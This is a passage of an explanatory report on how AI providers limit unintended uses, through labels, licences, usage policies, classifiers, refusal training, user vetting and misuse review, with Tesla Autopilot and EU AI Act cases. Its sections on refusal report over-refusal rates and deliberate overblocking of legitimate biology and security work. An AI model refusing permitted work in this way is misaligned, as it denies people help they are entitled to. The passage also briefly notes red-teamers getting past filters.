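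Two figures would be more informative: the share of actual unplanned uses that the tool had listed, and the share of listed uses that occurred. Suppose a tool lists 200 uses, and two years later people have used the product in ten unplanned ways, eight of which were on the list. The tool caught 80% of the unplanned uses, but only 4% of its list occurred. Whether the list was worth the time to read depends on how bad those eight uses were and how much it would have cost the company to prevent them.

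RiskLens came closest to a test over time. Its model learned from products and incidents up to October 2024, and GPT-4o still preferred its suggestions 85.3% of the time for products released later. This shows that the model's way of judging relevance didn't go out of date, but not that the later products had the accidents it suggested. The researchers could look for such accidents in their own data, although most of the products are probably too obscure for anyone to report on.

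Testing the tools on old products would be quicker, but the test would be fair only if the language model's training data ended before the uses became known. Otherwise the model might be repeating them from its training data.

It is also unclear whether better foresight changes what companies build. Some Farsight users said they would let people appeal the toxicity detector's decisions or would collect better examples, and one said they would reconsider whether to build the feature. They were commenting on an exercise, and nobody checked what they later did at work. The tools can help designers who haven't thought of a use, but another list of possible uses would probably not persuade managers who already ignore their staff's warnings, like those at X.

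A company with many product teams could test whether a tool for anticipating other uses changes what teams release by giving it to half of them at random. A year later, outsiders who didn't know which teams had used the tool could compare the released products, looking for changes such as a score removed or an extra test on a new group of users.

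## Do labels, licences and usage policies keep use within its limits?

A company that foresees an unwanted use can redesign its product, but stating that the product isn't meant for that use is cheaper. Providers state such limits in three kinds of document. A *label* describes what a system is and isn't for. A *licence* lets people copy and run a model on condition that they avoid certain uses. A *usage policy* sets rules for the provider's customers. Like warnings, the last measure in the machinery standard, all three depend on people reading and obeying them.

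### Labels

The usual label for an AI model is a *model card*, a short document published alongside it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the format, which includes a field for "out-of-scope" uses. The idea for this field came partly from warning labels on food and toys. One of the paper's examples is a model that isn't meant for texts shorter than 100 tokens, or about 75 words. A limit like that is useful because anyone can tell whether they are about to break it.

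Real cards are seldom so precise. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) collected 2,347 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share software and models. They searched for words related to ethics, set aside near-duplicates and read the remaining 265 documents. All 265 discussed ethics in some way, but only about 27% described any use as out of scope.

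The researchers found 87 out-of-scope statements, and about half concerned critical tasks. For example, the card for a model that predicts people's personality from their writing warns against using it for decisions about jobs, education or legal matters. Another 31% concerned the conditions of use. The card for Falcon-180B, a large language model, rules out production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". A company can easily claim to meet that condition, because it decides for itself whether its assessment was adequate.

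*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024), a larger study, examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. The section on training was filled in most consistently, while the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were most often empty. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads then rose moderately. This suggests that people notice whether a model has a good card, but it doesn't show that they read the section on limitations.

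A label isn't binding, and it often doesn't reach the person who needs it. If a software firm builds the personality model into a hiring product, a manager who uses it will probably never see the model's label. Even a warning that reaches the right person can fail, as the caution about COMPAS scores did in the Loomis case.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and Elaine Nsoesie want AI systems in healthcare to carry labels like those on prescription drugs. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi explains that a label should give the time, place and manner of a model's intended use, including when and where its data came from. For generative models, which can do many tasks, it should also list approved and unapproved uses. If a developer had tested a model for turning doctors' notes into billing codes, for example, the label would warn hospitals against using it to decide which patients see a specialist. Developers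 and deployers would write the first version, and somebody, perhaps a government health agency, would check the claims before anyone used the model on patients.

Off-label prescribing is common despite drug labels, so the comparison with drugs is less encouraging than it sounds. A drug label records how far the evidence goes, so that a doctor can know when a prescription goes beyond it. An AI label could do the same if someone outside the company checked it. Ghassemi also expects labels to change developers' behaviour, since a developer who must disclose that a model learned only from male users may find better data. That seems plausible, but only if the label is compulsory.

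### Licences

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the numbers that make it up, so that anyone can download and run a copy. Some developers attach a licence that lets people use, change and share the model, but includes *behavioural-use clauses* that forbid certain uses. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, forbids about a dozen, including harassing people, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same restrictions on the next person, so in principle the limits apply all along the supply chain, which a label can't ensure.

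Licences with behavioural-use clauses are common. McDuff and colleagues estimated in a 2024 paper that around 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted one by the end of 2023.

Behavioural-use clauses in a licence are hard to enforce. The licensor first has to learn that someone is breaking the terms on a computer it can't monitor. It then has to identify that person, sue them, possibly in another country, and persuade a court that the licence is binding. That last step is uncertain, partly because it isn't settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. The person harmed usually isn't a party to the licence, so they may be unable to rely on it. There seems to be no reported case of a court enforcing such a clause against someone who misused a model.

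Meta's terms for its open-weight Llama models forbid military use, but in practice the ban mainly restricted organisations that were willing to ask first. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at army institutions, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that any such use broke its policy, but it couldn't take the model back. A few days later, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

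The clauses may still do some good. A large company's lawyers will probably read a licence before its engineers build on the model, and a website that hosts models can cite the licence when it removes a model.

### Usage policies

A provider has much more control when people use its model through its own service. It knows which account sent a request, it can search the conversations for breaches (mostly with software), and it can close the account. The rules of the three largest American providers at the end of 2025 were similar in spirit:

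| Provider | Medical and legal advice | Other high-stakes uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved | No automated high-stakes decisions without human review, in areas such as jobs, housing and credit |
| Anthropic | A qualified professional must review advice before it reaches consumers, who must be told that AI was involved | The same conditions apply in insurance, finance, employment and housing |
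| Google | No deceptive claims of expertise, for example in health or law | No automated decisions that damage people's rights without human supervision, in areas such as jobs, healthcare and welfare |

These rules mostly require a human to be involved when AI is used in medicine or law, and none of them bans that use. They give little detail about how closely the person must check the output. OpenAI's rule is also hard to reconcile with the health section the company added to ChatGPT in 2026, where people ask about their own medical records with no professional present. Anthropic's conditions seem to be aimed at organisations that serve consumers, which leaves out somebody asking Claude about their own rash.

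OpenAI also lets customers publish custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, in an online store. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) found 6,233 medical GPTs in the store in January 2026 and examined 1,500 of them: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the ranking and 250 from the bottom. The researchers gave each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored how likely the GPT was to break OpenAI's policies on health consultations, scams, privacy and illegal activity. By this measure, 49.8% of the sample broke the rules. The rate was 54.3% among the most popular GPTs and 33.6% among the least popular.

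People rechecked a fifth of the results and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. The share for all 6,233 GPTs is probably lower than 49.8%, because the most popular ones, which look worse, make up two-thirds of the sample but less than a sixth of the total. They may look worse partly because their fuller descriptions give a judge more to object to.

The 49.8% figure partly reflects the researchers' own interpretation of OpenAI's policy, which they found vague. For example, the policy doesn't make clear whether a disclaimer turns forbidden medical advice into permitted information. The researchers had to write more concrete rules before Gemini could apply them. They also judged the GPTs on how they were advertised, not on what they told patients. But they separately asked each GPT a diagnostic question from a medical exam, and they mention only five that refused on the grounds that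 they couldn't give medical advice.

In the whole collection, 170 medical GPTs could send information to outside services, and Ogundoyin and colleagues could open a privacy policy for only 73 of them. Some of the others had broken links, which simple software could detect. Checking the store's main suppliers wouldn't take many reviewers either, because 20 accounts had published 26% of all the medical GPTs, and one account had published 690. OpenAI reviews GPTs automatically and by hand, so it may be catching many others before they appear in the store. Still, these results suggest that it doesn't enforce its medical rules very strictly.

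### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Vagueness was a much smaller problem in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The two sides argued for months over two specific limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

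American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using special models called Claude Gov. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. For example, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy, which the judge called "a purely contractual limit". Once the company hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. A safeguard on Claude Gov scores each prompt for risk, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

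In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, for different reasons. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. That kind of reason might appear on a label, and better models could eventually remove it. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance mainly because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and a better model would make that problem worse.

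The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power". Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call in real time whenever it wanted an exception. An army has good reason to dislike such an arrangement during a war. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

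Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a *supply-chain risk*, which would shut it out of defence work, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he also stressed how much the military already relied on Claude for tasks such as intelligence analysis. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. The company was formally designated a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

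Anthropic sued in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. On 27 August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The judge also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and that the day after the designation Michael had told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation under a 2018 law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that balancing the risks was up to the president and the secretary. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and listed the case as ongoing in November.

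The courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control over Claude. The appeals judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California judge found that Anthropic couldn't control a model after delivering it. Both can be true, because a model's training can make it refuse a task even when its maker doesn't know that anyone asked. So although the government could break the written rule without Anthropic knowing, it couldn't waive a refusal trained into the model.

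### Claude in the targeting system

The Pentagon was still using Claude when the United States began its attack on Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) describes Claude as part of Maven, a targeting system built by the software company Palantir. Maven reportedly uses Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them and match weapons to them.

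On the first day, a missile hit a school in the town of Minab and killed at least 120 children, according to Amnesty International. Several investigations concluded that the missile was probably American. According to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. A guest on the radio programme Science Friday noted that officials had also told the newspaper that AI was unlikely to be to blame. These reports do not establish whether Claude had any part in the strike.

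Amodei doesn't know either. He told Bloomberg in June that "we don't know exactly how these models were used", but he thought the use had complied with Anthropic's policy because a human makes the final decision. As The Next Web pointed out, he can't be confident of that without knowing what happened. He may well be right about the policy, though, because it prohibited *autonomous* killing and so seems to have allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to suggest targets, as long as people made the decisions.

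It is less clear how much those people decided. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That pace alone doesn't show that the review was a formality, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war. Fifty reviewers sharing the work around the clock would have had 72 minutes per target. But Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, has warned that adding Claude could dilute the role of human judgement. A person can satisfy a rule that requires only a human decision by spending a few seconds on it.

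### When a written limit works

A provider can enforce a written limit if it can identify the user, see the use and stop it. These cases differ a great deal on all three:

| Written limit | Can the provider identify the user? | Can it see the use? | Can it stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope field on a downloadable model's card | Rarely | No | No |
| Meta's ban on military use of Llama | Sometimes, from news or research papers | Rarely | No |
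| Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon | Yes | No | No, except by withholding future models |
| Anthropic's ban on using Claude Code for extortion | It knows the account, if not the person | Yes | Yes, by closing the account |
| OpenAI's rules for medical GPTs | It knows the account, if not the person | Yes | Yes, by removing the GPT |

The last two rows show that meeting the conditions isn't enough. Anthropic looked for extortion and acted when it found some. OpenAI is at least as well placed to police its own store, where the suspect products are openly advertised, yet many that appear to break its rules remain there. A provider also needs a clear rule and a reason to enforce it. Extortion is plainly a crime and embarrasses the company, whereas a popular medical chatbot brings in users and may help some of them.

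The Pentagon's case differs because the user was far more powerful than the provider. Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract, which it did at great cost, but it couldn't check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the old one. A future contract could partly solve this by letting an inspector with security clearance read the risk scores that Claude Gov already records. The inspector could report afterwards whether use had stayed within the limits, without needing the power to interrupt an operation, which was what the Pentagon most feared.

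## How can technical limits and monitoring restrict use?

The safeguard on Claude Gov scored prompts but couldn't block any of them. A provider can do both on its own public service. It can also choose what a model learns during training and later review how people used it.

### Leaving material out of the training data

If a developer removes documents on a dangerous subject from a language model's training text, the model never learns much about it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for such knowledge, but their general ability didn't suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore the missing knowledge.

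The main problem with removing dangerous knowledge from a model's training data is that it overlaps with useful knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A developer who removes too much may have to train the model again, and a model with a search tool can still look up the missing information.

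Filtering training data only works against misuse that depends on rare knowledge. Removing documents would not stop a teacher from using a clarity score as a grade, for example.

### Training a model to decline

Developers also train models on examples of requests to refuse. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but the model may learn to react to the wrong features of a request. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes the resulting fault, *over-refusal*, in which a model rejects harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. In earlier work, researchers wrote 250 safe test questions and found that individual words were a main cause of over-refusal. For example, a programmer who asks how to "kill" a frozen program might get a refusal.

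The legal study used questions from criminal law practice to test small models that a law office could run on its own computers. Mentioning legal authority sometimes made the models refuse more, and a separate study of cybersecurity found the same for explicit authorisation. This is a problem for honest off-label users, who would naturally try explaining their purpose.

A refusal can also be the wrong response to a real danger. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how the company worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, to train Claude to answer questions about self-harm more carefully instead of simply refusing. That seems right for a product that many people confide in.

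### Filters on requests and answers

A filter, or *classifier*, is a separate AI system that checks what the user asks and what the model writes. The provider can retrain it without changing the main model, so the filter is the easiest place to enforce a usage policy.

Filters use computing power and block some harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version of Anthropic's filters on 5,000 ordinary conversations. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

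Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both drawbacks by checking exchanges in two stages. A test that needs very little compute reads the model's internal activity and screens every exchange. Only suspicious exchanges go to a more accurate filter, which uses more compute and checks the question and answer together. Frequent false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't block anyone. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a single method that reliably got detailed answers to all the test questions.

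Those questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask a chatbot about. Hacking is harder to filter because the filters cover a lot more ordinary work.

### Why most flags are wrong

As with the hospital alarm, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

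- correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- wrong flags: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

About 98% of the flags are therefore wrong, and five harmful requests still get through. Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely change that percentage. Reducing the number of wrong flags helps more, but they can still outnumber the correct ones. If the filter flagged only 0.05% of all requests, as Cunningham and colleagues' system did, it would produce 500 flags. If 95 of those were correct, 81% would still be wrong.

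In the first example, a provider that closed every flagged account would punish about 53 honest people for each guilty one, assuming each request came from a different person. Like a face match, a flag is only a lead, and it is a reason to look more closely or give a more limited answer.

The wrong flags are also spread unevenly among users. Suppose security workers send 10,000 of the million requests and get half of the wrong flags. The filter then blocks a quarter of their honest requests but only about 0.25% of everyone else's. The provider sees an average of 0.5% and may think the filter is working well. Off-label users are probably wrongly flagged more often than most, since the filter's designers had few examples of off-label use.

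### Measured rates of wrongful refusal

The published rates differ enormously, mostly because they cover different requests:

| System | What the researchers or provider counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage filter, 2026 | Exchanges flagged in ordinary traffic | 0.05% |
| First-generation filter, 2025 | Additional refusals in ordinary conversations | 0.38% |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Sessions in which a filter stepped in | Under 5% |
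| Claude Opus 5 | Harmless test prompts that look harmful | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Legitimate biology research prompts | 57.9% |

The first three rates include any harmful requests that the filters caught, so they aren't pure error rates. The last two come from prompts chosen to be difficult. Most users will never see anything like them, though a biologist might every day.

The Opus 5 figure comes from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which counts the filter's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. The filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model declined another 6.2%, so retraining the model could fix only about a quarter of the refusals. The measured rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Across a wider set of prompts, a search for typical refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but judging the whole answers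 gave 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway.

The biology figure comes from *RefusalBench* (2026), in which three models refused more than half of the prompts that the researchers had written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused borderline prompts less often (51.9%) than legitimate ones, so its refusals didn't track risk very well. Mistral Large 3 refused fewer than 1% of prompts at every level of risk, which helps biologists doing legitimate work but isn't evidence of good judgment either.

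### Blocking too much on purpose

Some wrongful refusals are deliberate. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The filters allow only requests that look clearly safe, so someone who gets slightly past them usually reaches only harmless material.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes an alternative to refusal in which an older, less capable model answers the blocked request and the user sees a notice. This is a good compromise for someone asking about a blood test, who probably doesn't need the strongest model. It helps much less when a researcher chose Fable 5 because the older model wasn't good enough.

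At launch the filter stopped almost all questions about biology. In August Anthropic rewrote its rules with advice from experts, and in tests the filter passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Most health and classroom questions should now get through, but professional research in areas such as virology and drug development still doesn't. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a similar change for cybersecurity, with about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of that drop is because Anthropic now lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them.

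The filters still catch some harmless requests. The engineer Osmani lists a statistics calculator for clinical-trial data among the harmless requests that Fable 5 passed to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells people doing routine security work to expect "high fallback rates". To discourage coordinated attacks on the filters, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before answering, so a few honest users are charged for requests that were refused.

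Hidden limits are worse than visible ones because users who don't know about a limit can't complain about it or work out that another tool would do better. Fable 5 launched with a hidden restriction on using it to develop advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

### Keeping a product on its task

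A company that sells a narrow assistant can try to limit it to one job. The easiest way is to instruct the underlying model to discuss nothing else, but models don't always follow instructions. Leaving out the functions that other uses need is more dependable. For example, if a support assistant can't change the email address on an account, a thief can't take over the account by persuading the assistant to change it.

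Such limits block good uses too. A smart speaker that could only play music would have been useless for speech therapy. An off-topic message may also be the most important one, and "I can only help with essays" is a terrible reply to a pupil who tells a homework tool about abuse at home.

### Tesla Autopilot

The best-known dispute over limiting a system to its task is about Tesla's Autopilot, which steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that the steering function was for motorways and similar roads without crossing traffic, but drivers could still switch it on elsewhere. The manual also required drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel.

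After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers confine driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. The board investigates accidents but can't order changes, and Tesla replied that such a limit didn't make sense for driver assistance because the driver decides where to use it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much it let them do, and that this led to foreseeable misuse. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a part.

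In December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The update made the alerts more prominent, added checks on drivers who used the steering function away from motorways, and suspended the function for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention, but it didn't confine Autopilot to motorways. The following April, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing and drivers could reverse part of the change.

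The crash that led to the largest verdict happened in April 2019, well before the recall. George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

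In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026). That reduction would cut the total from about $243 million to about $172 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, and that Florida law limits them to that ratio. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make such systems had failed in committee in March.

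Tesla's strongest point was that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the automatic speed control. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that in a more recent crash, a driver in Texas pressed the pedal all the way down and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. Keeping Autopilot off that road might have made no difference. McGee's case seems different because he said he had trusted the car to brake for obstacles. If Autopilot had been unavailable on the road he was driving, he would have had less reason to look away, though he might have reached for the phone anyway.

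### Warnings, monitoring and limits on the road

A driver on a dull journey may have forgotten the warnings in a manual read months earlier, but *driver monitoring* checks what the driver is doing at the time. A sensor in the steering column can detect a hand on the wheel but not where the driver is looking, so a camera that tracks the eyes is a better check. Even a camera can act too late, because a car at 62 miles per hour travels about 270 feet in the three seconds a driver might take to react to an alert.

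A limit on road type doesn't depend on the driver's attention. General Motors' Super Cruise works only on roads that the company has mapped and approved, and it also uses a camera to watch the driver's eyes. Drivers lose the system on unapproved quiet roads where it might have helped, and someone has to keep the map up to date. Drivers may also dislike being filmed. The machinery standard would still rank such a limit ahead of monitoring and warnings, and the 211 crashes suggest that Tesla relied too much on warnings.

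Chatbots have equivalents of all three. A disclaimer is a warning, a filter monitors what the user is doing, and removing a function is like preventing a car's driving system from starting on the wrong kind of road. The last comparison is the weakest, because a car can look up what kind of road it is on, but a chatbot can't look up whether the person asking about a poison is a toxicologist.

### Checking who the user is

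Providers can partly solve that problem by asking people to prove who they are. In April 2026 OpenAI moved towards verifying users and away from restricting what its models do, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams a more permissive model for defensive work. Applicants show government identification, and since September individual members have also had to sign in with a physical security key (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*), so a stolen password is no longer enough to get in.

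Biology has similar schemes. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organisations, which must describe what they plan to do. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser limits in security and the life sciences, and only people the company has vetted can use it.

If a provider vets its users and almost nobody in the vetted group means harm, it can loosen the filter and accept that the filter will miss a larger share of harmful requests. But an identity document doesn't show what its owner will do, and vetting schemes suit people with a recognised job at a recognised organisation. A patient reading up on a rare disease or a student teaching herself security has no such affiliation to apply with. So far, Mythos 5.1 is available only to a set of American organisations.

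A provider can also lack the information it needs to enforce a rule. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with a new filter that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding.

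The strictest way to control access to a model is not to release it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The pause protects against misuse of those models but also gives up all their beneficial uses, planned or not.

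### Reviewing use after release

A filter must allow or block a request within seconds, often based on a single exchange. Reviewers who examine past exchanges can see patterns, such as a series of small edits to one stranger's photograph.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an inexpensive way to choose which conversations to review. After each response, Anthropic's system prompts Claude to judge whether the conversation involves a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. In tests on Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger filter had flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The stronger filter makes mistakes too, so these figures measure agreement between the two more than accuracy. A 1% error rate would mean about 10,000 wrong flags per million harmless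 conversations, which is why the urgency score matters. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted in seven areas, from fraud to surveillance.

Reviewing people's conversations requires storing them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage even for business customers, some of whose conversations had previously not been stored at all. It has since developed a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that a public test version opened in November. By default, the customer's staff do any human review, which should work well against a rogue employee but less well if the customer's management approved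 the misuse.

### Finding uses that nobody planned

All these methods look for harm that someone has already thought of. Usage logs can also reveal uses that nobody expected, if the provider can study them without reading everyone's conversations. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such tools, sets out the main steps:

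1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions together.
3. A model summarises each group, and the system drops groups that contain too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains details such as names.

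The system can detect kinds of use that nobody specified in advance. If teachers started pasting whole classes' essays into the homework tool, for example, the system would create a group for marking. A provider can also use this analysis to find harmless activities that its filters keep blocking.

The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare uses. The homework company expected about 100 messages a year about self-harm or abuse. A sample of one conversation in ten would include about ten of these, too few to pass the third step. Clio would therefore help the company find the teachers but not the children in danger, so the company needs a filter for those children's messages.

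*Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could slip through several privacy steps at once, because the steps may fail in similar ways. Even a summary that identifies no individual could reveal something sensitive about a small community. Anthropic says it audits the system regularly, but outsiders can't easily do the same because they aren't allowed to see the conversations.

### Models that anyone can download

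Filters, identity checks and reviews run on the provider's computers, so they don't apply to an open-weight model that people run on their own machines. The developer never sees those people's requests, so it also can't discover new uses, good or bad. A company that builds a service on the model can add its own filters, but someone who intends harm won't add them.

A downloaded model keeps only the technical limits built into it. Further training can remove its tendency to refuse requests, but adding knowledge it never had is harder. Filtering the training data is therefore much more valuable for open models than for a chatbot that its provider can monitor.

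The lack of monitoring also protects privacy. A defence lawyer who runs a small model on an office computer can keep a client's file away from any AI company. But if the model wrongly refuses to discuss the crime, its developer won't learn of the mistake unless the lawyer reports it.

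## Who is legally responsible for harm from a use the maker did not intend?

A developer that never sees how people use its model may still be legally responsible for the harm they do with it. Regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, sets out what companies must do before anyone gets hurt, and authorities can fine those that don't comply. Liability law determines who pays an injured person afterwards. Both depend on which uses the maker intended and which it should have foreseen, but they give very different weight to a written statement that a product is not for a certain use.

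### How the AI Act classifies a system

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. A system usually falls into this class because of its intended purpose. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing, with some exceptions. A model that scores writing is therefore high-risk if its provider sells it for ranking job applicants, but not if it is sold for polishing newsletters. The class also includes AI in products that already need an independent safety check, such as many medical devices.

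The provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended purpose. It should reduce risks through design where it can, then add safeguards, and give deployers the information they need. This is close to the order in the machinery standard. The instructions must describe foreseeable misuse that could endanger people's health, safety or rights, and human oversight arrangements must take misuse into account too. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

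The duty to consider misuse applies only to systems already classified as high-risk. The Act therefore doesn't require the newsletter tool's provider to look for misuse, even predictable misuse such as employers using the tool to rank applicants. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models do have a separate duty to assess large-scale risks.

The list also omits some of the most common unplanned uses, such as confiding in a chatbot or asking one about a lease. A chatbot used for medical advice could be high-risk as a medical device, but that again depends on the purpose its provider states.

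### When the deployer takes over the provider's duties

Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The gate-entry system shows how this might work:

| Use of the gate system | Status under the AI Act | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a worker matches a badge | Not high-risk | The original provider, though it has few |
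| Assessing workers by how often they are late | Probably high-risk | The employer |
| Searching security footage for an unknown suspect | High-risk | The police force |
| Detecting which workers look angry | Generally banned | Nobody may put it to this use |

An employer in the second row would have to test the system for its new purpose, document it and assess whether it complies. That seems fair, because the employer chose the use and may be the only one who knows about it. But the employer probably doesn't have the training data or the original test results.

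The Act partly solves this by requiring the original provider to cooperate and share information, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the instructions may therefore leave the employer with duties it can't fulfil. This might stop the employer from going ahead, which would sometimes be a good result.

It is also unclear whether an employer "modifies" a system's purpose by using it differently without altering the software or its documents. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave this question to separate guidelines on Article 25, which the European Commission is still preparing.

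### Systems presented as good for almost anything

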